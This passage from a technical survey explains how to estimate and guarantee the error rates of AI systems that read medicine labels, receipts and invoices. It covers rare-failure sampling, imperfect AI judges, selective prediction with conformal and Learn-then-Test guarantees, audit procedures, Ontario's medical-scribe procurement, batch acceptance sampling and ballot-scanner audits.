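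Many benchmarks collect hard cases to find faults, and Zhao distinguishes this from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A count of faults can't replace that estimate. In a study of IBM software, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those would prevent one failure in 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. A test set of difficult labels is therefore useful to the developer, but its error rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

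Zhao also considers variation within one task. People photograph the same label from different angles and in different light, and a model may read one photo correctly and another wrongly. A test with one neat photo per label would miss this variation. A random sample of users' own photos already includes it, so the evaluator shouldn't allow for it again.

The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has validated it as a whole. Its main difficulty is getting enough data, because no organisation can test 15,000 readings for each user, and privacy rules may prevent it from learning what each user photographs. Subgroup limits would partly solve this, because if the error rate is below 0.02% in every stratum, it is below 0.02% for every mix of strata. Showing that would require about 15,000 error-free readings per stratum, and users could still differ in ways that the strata don't capture.

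### Estimating "five nines"

Engineers use "five nines" to mean 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. It takes about 300,000 error-free trials to show that a system is this reliable. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate such rates with less testing. They tested three small language models on school mathematics problems made from nine templates. Software filled in the names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each template.

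The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method exploits this in three steps:

1. It samples versions of a problem at random and records which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Over ten rounds, it shifts the sampling towards the names and numbers that appear in the failures.
3. It estimates the overall failure rate, giving less weight to versions that it sampled more often than normal.

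The last step, called importance sampling, uses the formula

estimated rate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ,

where *f*ᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, *P*ᵢ is the normal probability of version *i*, and *Q*ᵢ is its probability in the test. For example, if a test uses blurred photos ten times as often as users do, each error on a blurred photo counts as a tenth of an error.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer problems than random sampling for an equally precise estimate. In every other case the reduction was at most about 17-fold, and often less than threefold. The best case also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem. With four answers, the reduction for the same model and template almost disappeared. Kim and colleagues could also distinguish between models that all looked nearly perfect, with failure rates on one template from 0.025% to 0.061%.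 These rates are still 25 to 61 times higher than the 0.001% failure rate that corresponds to five nines.

Nobody has shown that the method works for reading images. It needs inputs that software can vary in a controlled way, with a known probability for each version. A program could draw labels with different fonts, doses, angles and amounts of blur, but the error rate on drawn labels may differ from the rate on real ones. In the instrument tests, training on synthetic gauges raised accuracy much more on synthetic images than on real ones. An app that reads each label once would also have a different error rate from one that takes a majority vote of several readings.

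The method also works less well when the test finds no errors. Suppose 5% of users' photos are blurred, and an evaluator tests 10,000 blurred and 5,000 clear photos without finding an error. The error rate on clear photos could still be as high as 0.06%, and clear photos make up 95% of use, so the upper bound on the overall error rate is about 0.057%. With 15,000 photos in their natural proportions, it would have been 0.02%. Concentrating on hard cases reduces the number of photos needed to estimate an error rate once errors appear, but it weakens the guarantee if none do, unless the evaluator has other evidence that the easy cases are safe.

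### Scoring with an imperfect judge

Checking 15,000 readings by hand is expensive, so evaluators often ask another model to judge them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that allows for the judge's mistakes. People label a small set of outputs, which gives estimates of two rates: the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real errors that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of correct outputs that it flags by mistake. The judge then scores a much larger set. If the limit on the true error rate is α, the judge should flag a share of

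α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

when the system is exactly at the limit. The system passes if the judge flags clearly less than this. The required margin grows when the human-labelled set is small, because the two rates are then less certain.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on text, using toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. It kept the rate of wrong approvals close to the intended 5%. With a good judge, it approved more of the systems that deserved to pass than a test on the human-labelled set alone, but with a poor judge, the human-labelled set alone did better. Prediction-powered inference, an existing technique that uses human labels to correct an average of the judge's scores, usually approved more good systems than the new method.

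The formula is hard to use when the limit is very low. Suppose a judge catches 95% of wrong doses and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. It would flag 1.000% of a perfect system's readings, and 1.019% if the system were exactly at the 0.02% limit. To detect a difference that small, the evaluator would have to know the judge's false positive rate extremely precisely, which would take hundreds of thousands of human-checked readings. Checking 15,000 of the system's readings by hand would be far less work. The judge's true positive rate is just as hard to estimate, since 15,000 readings from a system at the limit would contain only about three errors.

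Feng and colleagues describe their guarantee as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that their approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures, and a test of dose readings has to measure rare failures. The method is better suited to limits on more common errors, such as a 5% limit on false statements in image descriptions.

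For doses and account numbers, an evaluator with a reliable answer key can score most readings by exact comparison. People then need to check only the mismatches, such as "0.1 g" for "100 mg". Having a model judge the mismatches instead can bring back the errors that exact comparison avoided. *VisualNeedle*, for example, reports that its judge rejected a reading of four Chinese characters on an ornament because the key had only the first two, and counts this as the judge's mistake. The judge would have been right under a rule that treats extra text as an error, so the evaluator has to decide how to treat extra text before scoring starts.

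## Can a model that declines doubtful readings carry a guaranteed error rate?

A model that declines doubtful readings can carry a guaranteed error rate, but only for documents like the ones used to set its threshold, and it often has to decline many readings to meet that rate. In a study of shop receipts that capped errors at 10%, the share of fields a system could release fell from 32% to 6% as the assumptions behind the guarantee became more realistic.

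### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow showed that when the probability of each error is known, the best rule is to release a reading if its probability of being wrong is below a fixed threshold and reject it otherwise. No other rule gives a lower error rate at the same coverage, because every rejected reading is at least as likely to be wrong as any released one. The threshold can be set from costs, as in Lonkar's rule for sending fields to review.

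A VLM doesn't supply exact probabilities. Selective prediction replaces them with a confidence score and uses labelled examples to find out how far that score can be trusted:

1. The system gives each reading a score, from one or more of the confidence signals described earlier.
2. People mark a sample of readings as right or wrong. This is the calibration set.
3. The evaluator picks the lowest threshold that keeps errors rare enough among the calibration readings above it.
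4. In use, the system releases readings above the threshold and abstains on the rest.

The score has to rank right readings above wrong ones, but it doesn't have to be a true probability. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) improved the ranking by having models show the crops of the image they had zoomed in on. A small second model then scored whether the answer was right, whether the crops showed the relevant region, and whether the answer fitted them. On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 8.1% of the questions at an error rate of 20%, compared with almost none when the score was trained only on whether answers were right. The method doesn't formally guarantee an error rate.

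Even a perfect score can't avoid abstention if the model is wrong too often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, gives the minimum. If a model gets a share μ of all readings wrong and the limit on released readings is α, the system must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

In the best case, every reading the system withholds is wrong. If 30 of 100 readings are wrong and the limit is 10%, the system must then withhold about 22, leaving 78 readings, of which 8 are wrong.

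### Two kinds of guarantee

Suppose a threshold releases 100 calibration readings and 9 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 9%, but the true rate could easily be 12%. Conformal risk control makes a small allowance for this by adding one imaginary error. With *n* calibration readings in total, it takes the lowest threshold at which

(wrong readings released + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the next reading will be both released and wrong is then at most α, averaged over all the calibration samples that the evaluator might have drawn. This is a share of all readings, like the 1% error rate of the 1990s cheque readers, so at 50% coverage it allows a selective risk of 2α. Document systems therefore often divide by the number of readings released:

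(wrong readings released + 1) / (readings released + 1) ≤ α.

Both versions aim to control the average error rate. If a thousand banks each calibrated a system on their own sample, their average error rate would stay within the limit, but many of the banks could exceed it.

Learn-then-Test gives a guarantee to the individual bank. For each candidate threshold, it supposes that the true selective risk is above α and calculates how likely such a good result would then be. If the threshold releases *k* calibration readings and *e* of them are wrong, that probability is at most

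*p* = P(Bin(*k*, α) ≤ *e*),

where Bin(*k*, α) is the number of errors in *k* independent readings with error rate α. The threshold passes if *p* is no greater than a chosen value δ. With δ = 10%, the bank can be 90% confident that its true selective risk is within the limit.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the procedure has to correct for that. It can divide δ among the thresholds, or test them in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The table shows how many errors each rule allows in 100 released readings when the limit is 10%.

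| Rule | Errors allowed |
|---|---|
| Average guarantee, with one imaginary error | 9 |
| 90% confidence, one threshold tested | 5 |
| 90% confidence, δ divided among ten thresholds | 3 |

A method's name doesn't reliably show which guarantee it gives, so a buyer should ask whether the guarantee holds on average or with a stated probability. Kotte, for example, uses "conformal risk control" for a procedure of the second kind.

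When its assumptions hold, the stronger guarantee works well. Kotte tested it on text tasks with 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit. Over five random splits of the data, the most efficient of three versions certified 409 thresholds, and only one exceeded its limit on the test data. But in a single split, that version certified only 80 of the 716 combinations, largely because many of the models were wrong too often to meet limits of 5% to 20%.

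### What a guarantee costs on receipts

In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Bhaskar Gurram applied both kinds of guarantee to 13,859 fields from 800 receipts. Claude Sonnet 5 read the receipts' OCR text, not the images, so the results show how well a system can vet extracted values but don't test visual reading. The model got 49.0% of the fields right by automatic scoring. Even with a perfect confidence score, the system could therefore release at most 54% of the fields while keeping errors to 10% of those released.

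The confidence score combined the model's stated confidence, the agreement among three samples, and several checks of whether the receipt supported the value. One check lowered the score of values that appeared in many places, since a bare "2" matches almost any receipt. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

The usual average guarantee failed in three ways:

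- **Fields on one receipt tend to fail together.** This roughly halved the effective size of the calibration set. In an earlier run with 6,901 fields, the average error rate was 10.5%, and half of the splits exceeded the limit.
- **A score looks too good on the data that trained it.** When Gurram fitted a flexible score and its threshold on the same fields, the system released 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong and 95% of splits exceeded the limit. With separate receipts for the two steps, it released 26.6%, of which 9.2% were wrong.
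- **Tied scores can leave no usable threshold.** A software fault had set one signal to zero for every field, so the combined score took only 257 distinct values, compared with 1,702 in intact data. A threshold must release tied fields together or not at all. The smallest set it could release had 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so no threshold could pass.

Stated confidence is prone to ties. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used only 13 different values on the same kind of task.

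Gurram then corrected these faults and compared guarantees of increasing strength, all with a 10% limit.

| Guarantee | Coverage | Errors among released fields | Splits over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average, flexible score | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| On average, simpler score | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| 90% confidence, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
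| 90% confidence, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The system with the highest coverage exceeded the 10% limit in almost half of the splits, so a business that calibrated it once would have only a slightly better than even chance of staying within the limit.

Only the 6.0% result rests on an assumption that suits receipts, namely that separate receipts are independent. But the procedure behind it found no usable threshold in 19 of the 40 splits, and released about 11% of fields in the other 21. It also limits a slightly different quantity, the average of the error rates on individual receipts, so a receipt with one released field counts as much as one with twenty.

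The stronger guarantee accounts for only part of the drop in coverage from 31.8% to 6.0%, because the 31.8% was also achieved with a better confidence score. Even the 6.0% is on the high side, because Gurram fitted the score on the same receipts used to set the threshold. When Gurram used separate receipts for the two steps, coverage fell to 0.6%, mainly because only half as many receipts were left to set the threshold.

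Three people, working blind, judged 149 fields that a version of the flexible system had released and found 2 wrong. That is an error rate of 1.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 4.8%), compared with 9.7% by automatic scoring. Gurram attributes the gap to overly harsh automatic labels, since 21% of the supposed errors on receipts were actually correct. But removing 21% of the errors would only lower the rate from 9.7% to about 7.7%. The labels must have been wrong much more often among the released fields, or the sample was unusually good.

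The labels and datasets come from VerifyDocBench, Gurram's companion benchmark. The benchmark includes one set of readings that GPT-4o made from images, but the guarantees in the table don't cover that set.

### A bank's three channels of evidence

Staff at the Singapore bank OCBC studied models that do read the page image. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 900 documents from three public collections. Their system scores each extracted value on three channels of evidence:

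- Perception covers whether the print is sharp and large enough, whether the value contains easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and how closely it matches the output of separate OCR software.
- Layout covers whether the value is where that field normally appears. The system retrieves the 50 most similar pages from its archive and compares the value's position relative to a nearby label.
- Validation covers formats, check digits, sums, and whether the other VLM returned the same value.

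A model built from many small decision trees combines its inputs into one probability, and Learn-then-Test sets the threshold. If the two VLMs disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher score.

Jin and colleagues measure the quality of the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' stated confidence and the agreement among their repeated answers reached only 0.54 to 0.74. The three channels raised this to between 0.90 and 0.99.

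| Documents | Values extracted correctly (Qwen / Gemini) | Approved by stated confidence | Approved by three channels | Approved using both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 51.7% / 53.8% | 1.6% / 0.1% | 39.3% / 42.6% | 49.4% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60.2% / 63.9% | 0.1% / 7.0% | 66.3% / 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Advertising order forms | 63.3% / 63.7% | 2.9% / 0.1% | 60.5% / 66.9% | 70.8% |

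The approval figures are for a 10% error limit and are much better than those from stated confidence. One example shows why. Gemini gave an issue date of 08/06/2020 with a stated confidence of 99.5%. It had read the digits correctly, but they were the print date in the footer. The combined score was 8.3%, because issue dates seldom appear there. Qwen's correct date scored 94.3%.

On the synthetic invoices, the system's coverage is close to the maximum possible. Qwen extracted 60.2% of the values correctly, so no method could approve more than 66.9% of all values at a 10% error limit, and the three channels approved 66.3%. A better confidence score would add almost nothing, and higher coverage would require more accurate extraction.

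Relaxing the limit on these invoices would also add very few correct approvals. The system approves 62.4% of Qwen's values at a 5% limit and 74.8% at a 20% limit. Because it already approves nearly all the correct values at 5%, fewer than one of the 12.4 extra approvals per 100 values can be correct.

The guarantee has weak points that matter to a bank. Jin and colleagues don't state the confidence level behind their thresholds, and they don't say whether the procedure accounts for several fields coming from one page. Their rule for comparing dates also treats two dates as the same if they share at least two components, such as the month and the year, so 21 July 2020 matches 22 July 2020. An error limit based on labels from this rule wouldn't protect a payment deadline from a misread day.

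Using a second model has its own risk. Gurram reports from a companion study that simple ways of choosing between several extractors tend to keep the dominant model's fabrications.

### Agreement across shifted views

Another approach is to disturb the image slightly and see whether the reading survives. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, had models read each image five times: once as it was and four times after a small shift, crop or change of scale. The system discards outputs that are implausibly long for the size of the print. It then releases the most common reading if all of these conditions hold:

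- At least three outputs remain.
- One reading is more common than any other.
- At least half of the remaining outputs match it exactly.
- The remaining outputs differ from it by no more than 40% of their characters on average.

The main test used 3,000 cropped images of single words. LLaVA-Phi3, a small model, made catastrophic errors on 33.7 of every 1,000 images when it had to answer every time. With the rule, it released 89.5% of its readings, and catastrophic errors fell to 0.3 per 1,000 released. A threshold on token probability, set to release about the same share of readings, left 19.6 per 1,000. The five readings took 4.5 times as long as one.

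"Catastrophic" here means a character error rate of at least 200%. An output can only reach that level if it is at least twice as long as the true text, so the length check is well suited to catching such errors. Reading "100 mg" as "200 mg" would not count as catastrophic. Ordinary mistakes remained common. Only 76.69% of the released readings matched the true text exactly, so about 630 of the roughly 2,700 were wrong. Among the withheld readings, 13.22% were exact matches, so the rule did separate easier images from harder ones.

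Gong and colleagues describe their control as empirical. They fixed the rule in advance and measured the results, but they give no formal guarantee for new images. Learn-then-Test would provide one and could use the agreement score as its input. The score would still be high for a misreading that the model repeated in all five views.

### Checking claims and following fixed rules

A model can also check its own statements. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) split each description of an image into separate claims and asked the same model whether each claim was true. They scored each claim by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" and used Learn-then-Test to choose the threshold. Because the procedure tested up to 20,000 thresholds at once, it guaranteed a limit of 17% rather than the nominal 10%.

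On scanned receipts, the system withheld every claim in 40% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and 53% of Phi-3.5-Vision's. The reported error rates were 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision, but these averages count a description with no remaining claims as error-free. Without the empty descriptions, LLaVA-1.5's error rate is 12.5%, above the nominal limit. The 17% guarantee has the same weakness, since a system that withheld everything would have an error rate of zero.

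Fixed rules can replace the confidence score. In *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening*, Nagayi, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks whether food packages would need a warning under proposed South African rules. A sugar warning, for example, requires both sugar content above the threshold and added sugar in the ingredients. The system uses conventional OCR first, uses a VLM only for missing or unclear evidence, and abstains if the evidence is still incomplete.

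Of 60 products that people could classify from the photos, the system decided 39 and got 38 right. But only 47 of the VLM's 61 usable nutrition readings (77%) were correct. On a packet of split peas, the VLM read 0.7 g of sugar per 100 g instead of 2.7 g, which didn't affect the decision about a warning because both values were far below the 10 g threshold. The high accuracy therefore applies to the warnings, and someone who needed the sugar content itself, such as a person with diabetes, couldn't rely on the readings.

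### What voids a guarantee

These statistical guarantees all assume that new readings come from the same source as the calibration readings. New document types break that assumption. When Kotte set thresholds on one text dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as errors came to light didn't solve the problem. One monitor released answers only while it could certify the error rate. It never exceeded the limit, but it needed the correct answer even for the items it withheld. Kotte proves that no system can keep such a guarantee under arbitrary change if it gets feedback only on the answers it releases.

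Jin and colleagues argue that an invoice with an unfamiliar layout would get a low score and go to a person. This is plausible, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that unfamiliar layouts get low scores.

Even if the model reads each kind of photo as well as before, its error rate can also exceed the limit when the mix of familiar documents changes, for example if blurred photos become more common. Setting a separate threshold for each kind prevents this.

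Changing the model also voids the guarantee. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that any fine-tuning or new version requires recalibration, including updates that a provider makes behind the same programming interface. Even after recalibration, the guarantee may be much less useful for the new model. On receipts from the same collection, Gurram's procedures with a stated confidence level released at most 0.5% of fields for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5-14B.

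Tuning on the calibration data is easier to overlook. Besides fitting the score and the threshold on the same fields, a developer might try several prompts or ways of grouping fields and report the best. The headline result in an earlier draft of Gurram's paper had an actual error rate of 12.2% at 11.4% coverage, partly because of such a choice. Developers can avoid this by settling everything except the threshold before looking at the calibration labels.

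A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the calibration labels. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues changed 15% of theirs at random, abstention rose from 25% to 77%. Labels that mark wrong readings as correct, such as those produced by the lenient date rule, would instead reduce abstention by allowing a threshold that is too low.

Finally, these guarantees cover only the values that a model returns, so a requirement has to limit omissions separately.

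### From 10% to 0.02%

Most of these studies set error limits of 5% to 20%. The example requirement for medicine labels allows 0.02%, which is 500 times stricter than 10%. At a 10% limit, an accounts department that released 1,000 account numbers could send 100 payments to the wrong account. Such a limit may suit a search index, or a first pass in which people check every value.

Stricter limits need far more calibration data. To certify an error rate of 0.02% at 90% confidence, about 11,500 independent calibration readings must pass the threshold without an error. Gurram used about 6,900 fields for calibration, so even a perfect result on all of them would only have shown an error rate below about 0.033%. The amount of data needed also depends on the bound used. The simplest one Kotte tested adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate, and would need about 37 million error-free readings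 to certify 0.02%.

More data won't help if confident readings are wrong too often. In Gurram's run with 6,901 fields, about 4.5% of the most confident 1% were wrong. That figure comes from few fields, and the labels overcount errors, but it is more than 200 times the medicine app's limit. On a benchmark of high-resolution photographs, Rodriguez and Rohrbach could release 14.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at a 1% error rate, although 90.1% of all its answers were right. To certify a dose reader at 0.02%, a developer would need a confidence score whose highest-scoring readings include fewer than one error in 5,000.

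## How is a reading system audited before and during use?

An audit before use tests one version of a system on one sample of images. The result holds only while the system and the kinds of images users send stay the same, so auditing has to continue during use.

### Before use

The order of the steps matters, because anyone who has seen the results can choose rules that suit them.

1. The buyer writes down the error limits, error classes, sample size and scoring rules, including how to treat illegible fields.
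2. The developer freezes the model, prompt, image processing and confidence threshold, and the auditor records the version of each.
3. The auditor draws the test images from real submissions, without the developer's help.
4. Two people transcribe each image without seeing the system's output, and a third settles their differences.
5. The auditor runs the system once on each image, by the same route that customers use, and counts every timeout and unusable output.
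6. The auditor calculates the coverage and an upper confidence bound for each error limit.
7. The auditor repeats the calculation for each subgroup and reads every critical error individually.
8. The auditor stores the evidence for each reading.

Reading the errors individually shows whether they share a cause. Ten wrong account numbers suggest a general weakness if they come from ten suppliers, but a single fault if they all come from one supplier's new invoice layout. The developer may be able to fix that fault, but the fixed version then needs testing on new images. Lonkar, in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, also recommends reporting results separately for layouts the developer worked with and layouts new to the system.

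The stored evidence should include the image region a value came from, the text as printed, the cleaned-up value, the confidence score, the software versions and any reviewer changes. For example, the image region would show at once that Gemini's wrong issue date in the OCBC study came from the footer. But a VLM can point to the wrong region, so the auditor also has to check a sample of the regions.

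A system that passes the test can be introduced in stages. Lonkar proposes starting in shadow mode, in which the system reads real documents but nobody acts on its output. In the next stage people check every critical field, and the system later handles narrow, low-risk categories alone. Shadow mode also lets an organisation compare the system with its own staff on the same documents.

### Ontario's test of medical scribes

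Ontario's purchase of AI medical scribes shows what can happen when a buyer skips some of these steps. A scribe listens to a doctor and a patient and writes the notes, so it works from speech, not images. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave all vendors the same two recordings of simulated conversations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 vendors that won approval had submitted notes with errors:

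- Nine systems invented something, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and six of them did so in both.

These figures count systems, not notes, so they don't mean that 60% of notes would name the wrong drug. Two conversations are too few to establish any one system's error rate. Even if a vendor had submitted two perfect notes, the 95% upper bound on its share of faulty notes would have been 78%.

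The errors also had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

Vendors produced the notes themselves and submitted them with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. The Auditor General of Ontario warned that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, but did not report that any had. If half of a system's notes contain invented information, a vendor that processes a recording five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one note without any.

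Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations, but it rejected the advice to give accuracy more weight. Minimum scores matter more than the weight given to accuracy, for the same reason that Lonkar's framework has gates.

According to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. Official guidance told doctors to review the notes, but the approved systems did not have to make them confirm that they had. Supply Ontario will look into requiring this. Since a confirmation would show only that a doctor clicked a button, measuring how many errors the doctor catches would still require a test with known errors.

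### Random checks and planted images

Once a system is in use, staff check the readings it flags as doubtful, which shows how many good readings it withholds. These checks don't cover the readings it releases. To estimate how many of those are wrong, people have to transcribe a random sample of them from the images, again without seeing the system's output first.

The larger this sample is, the sooner staff are likely to find a problem. Suppose they check 100 released readings a day and an update raises the critical error rate to 1%. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one critical error within three days. If the update raises the rate to only 0.1%, they need 30 days to have the same chance.

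An auditor can also plant images with known answers among the normal ones, some paired with deliberately wrong readings to test whether reviewers catch the errors. The planted images have to look ordinary, or reviewers will take unusual care with them. The software also has to remove them before anyone acts on their readings, for example by paying a fictitious invoice.

A fixed set of planted images can also reveal changes to the system. Since the images stay the same, the system must have changed if their readings change by more than the usual variation between runs. With 300 images, there is a 95% chance that an update affecting 1% of readings will alter at least one of the readings in the set. But the auditor chose these images, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate in normal use.

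Changes in what users send need separate monitoring. A rise in blurred photos, unfamiliar layouts or timeouts is an early warning that can be detected without knowing the correct readings. Lonkar notes that these signs can't show that the error rate has risen. The right response is therefore to check more readings from the new kind of input.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Some work can wait for a check. Suppose an accounts department reads 10,000 invoices overnight and pays them the next day. In acceptance sampling, staff check a random sample of the account numbers each morning and release the whole batch only if they find no more than a set number of errors. The binomial formula used for test sizes gives the chance that a batch gets through:

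| Wrong account numbers in the batch | Chance of release: 300 checks, no errors allowed | Chance of release: 628 checks, up to two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Both plans stop 95% of batches with a 1% error rate. The shorter plan also stops about a quarter of batches with only ten wrong numbers, while the longer one rarely does.

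When a batch fails, staff recheck all of it. If they corrected every error, the 300-check plan would keep the long-run average error rate at or below about 0.12%, no matter how badly the model performed. This average is highest when the model gets 0.33% of the numbers wrong. Staff would then reject 63% of the batches, and the others would go out with about 33 wrong numbers each. People miss some errors when they recheck, so the real average would be higher.

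A plan like this catches a breakdown, but it can't hold each batch to a very low error limit. A limit of 0.02%, or two wrong numbers in 10,000, would mean checking most of each batch. Evidence for such a low rate has to build up over many batches from an unchanged system. Batch sampling doesn't suit a medicine-label app, because its users need the dose straight away.

### Why complaints undercount fabricated readings

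People complain about an error only if they notice it, and they are less likely to notice a plausible one. Suppose an app garbles 100 doses and gives plausible wrong values for another 100, and users notice 80% of the garbled doses and 5% of the plausible errors. If one in ten of those who notice complains, the developer would receive, on average, eight complaints about the garbled doses and 0.5 about the plausible errors.

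Complaints can fall while the danger grows. If a new model replaced all the garbled doses with plausible wrong ones, the expected number of complaints would drop from 8.5 to 1, but there would still be 200 wrong doses. Complaints can reveal new kinds of fault, but they are a poor measure of how common each kind is.

### Combining human and automatic checks

Prediction-powered inference, which Feng and colleagues compared with their own method, combines a small human-checked sample with the results of an automatic checker, such as a second model, on many more readings. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human-checked sample to measure the checker's bias, then subtract that bias from its result on the large set:

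estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃*ᵢ) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ).

Here *f* is 1 if the checker flags a reading as wrong, *y* is 1 if people find it wrong, *n* is the number of readings that people check, and *N* is the number that only the checker evaluates.

Suppose an archive wants to know how often its system misreads names. People check 1,000 readings and find 40 errors, a rate of 4%. An automated checker flags 36 of those errors and raises 6 false alarms on the same readings. It therefore flags 42 readings, or 4.2%, which overstates the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. The checker flags 4.5% of another 50,000 readings, so subtracting 0.2 points gives a corrected estimate of 4.3%.

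The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²₍f−y₎/*n* + σ²₍f₎/*N*),

where the two variances are those of the checker's error and of its flags. That gives 4.3% ± 0.6 points. The human checks alone would give 4.0% ± 1.2 points, and the archive would need about 3,500 of them to match the narrower interval.

The gain depends on how often the checker and the people disagree, as the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows. If the checker caught only 25 of the 40 errors and raised 75 false alarms, the interval would widen to ±1.8 points, which is worse than ignoring the checker. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the checker a weight λ, chosen from the data. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human checks. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the checker is biased, according to *Which Metrics Save the Most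 Human Annotation?* (2026).

This correction is necessary even if the checker almost always agrees with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons of systems using raw automatic scores. With many common measures of agreement, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software applies the correction and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

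The people must check a random sample of the same kind of readings, and the developer must not have tuned the checker on that sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of very few human labels by putting limits on how often the checker can err. Its method introduces a small bias, which is risky for an auditor who has to decide whether a system passes.

Prediction-powered inference, like Feng and colleagues' method, is unsuitable for a limit of 0.02%. If the checker and the people agreed on all 1,000 readings, the formula would treat the checker as perfect, although the checker could still miss errors in up to 0.3% of readings, 15 times the limit.

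### Ballot scanners

US elections combine a numerical accuracy requirement for ballot scanners, a laboratory test and, in some places, a check of the paper ballots after the vote. Version 2.0 of the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) requires a voting system to read at least 10 million ballot positions without error, according to a ruling by the US Election Assistance Commission, EAC (2023). Ballot positions are the places a voter can mark, such as the oval next to a name, including those left unmarked.

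By the rule of three, 10 million error-free positions show an error rate below about one in 3.3 million, if errors are independent. Version 1.0 had a target of one error in 10 million positions, but a system could pass with about 1.55 million error-free positions, enough to show a rate below one in 500,000. A scanner that exactly met the old target would fail the new 10-million-position test about 63% of the time.

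The 10 million positions cover the whole voting system, which may include several kinds of device. The laboratory decides how to divide the positions among the devices, subject to the EAC's approval, so one type of scanner may read far fewer than 10 million. The laboratory also decides whether a modified system needs a new accuracy test.

Few voting systems have met the new guidelines so far. EAC (2025) announced the first certification in July 2025, and EAC (2026) lists a second from that November, with five more systems or versions under test. Older systems keep their certification and remain on sale, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration*. ES&S, a large manufacturer, states in its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that its systems now in use are certified under version 1.0.

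A laboratory test can't show that the scanners worked on election day, so the guidelines also require that a voting system "is auditable and enables evidence-based elections". Verified Voting, an election-security group, welcomed this principle. The strongest such check is a risk-limiting audit. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

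In one version for a race between two candidates, officials start with the number 1. They multiply it by 2*s* for each sampled ballot for the reported winner, where *s* is the winner's reported share, and by 2(1 − *s*) for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the number reaches 1 divided by the risk limit. With a reported share of 55% and a risk limit of 5%, they multiply by 1.1 or 0.9 and stop at 20. If the reported shares are right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, whether 50,000 or 5 million people voted. At a reported share of 51%, it takes about 15,000. If the reported winner actually tied or lost, the number would have at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

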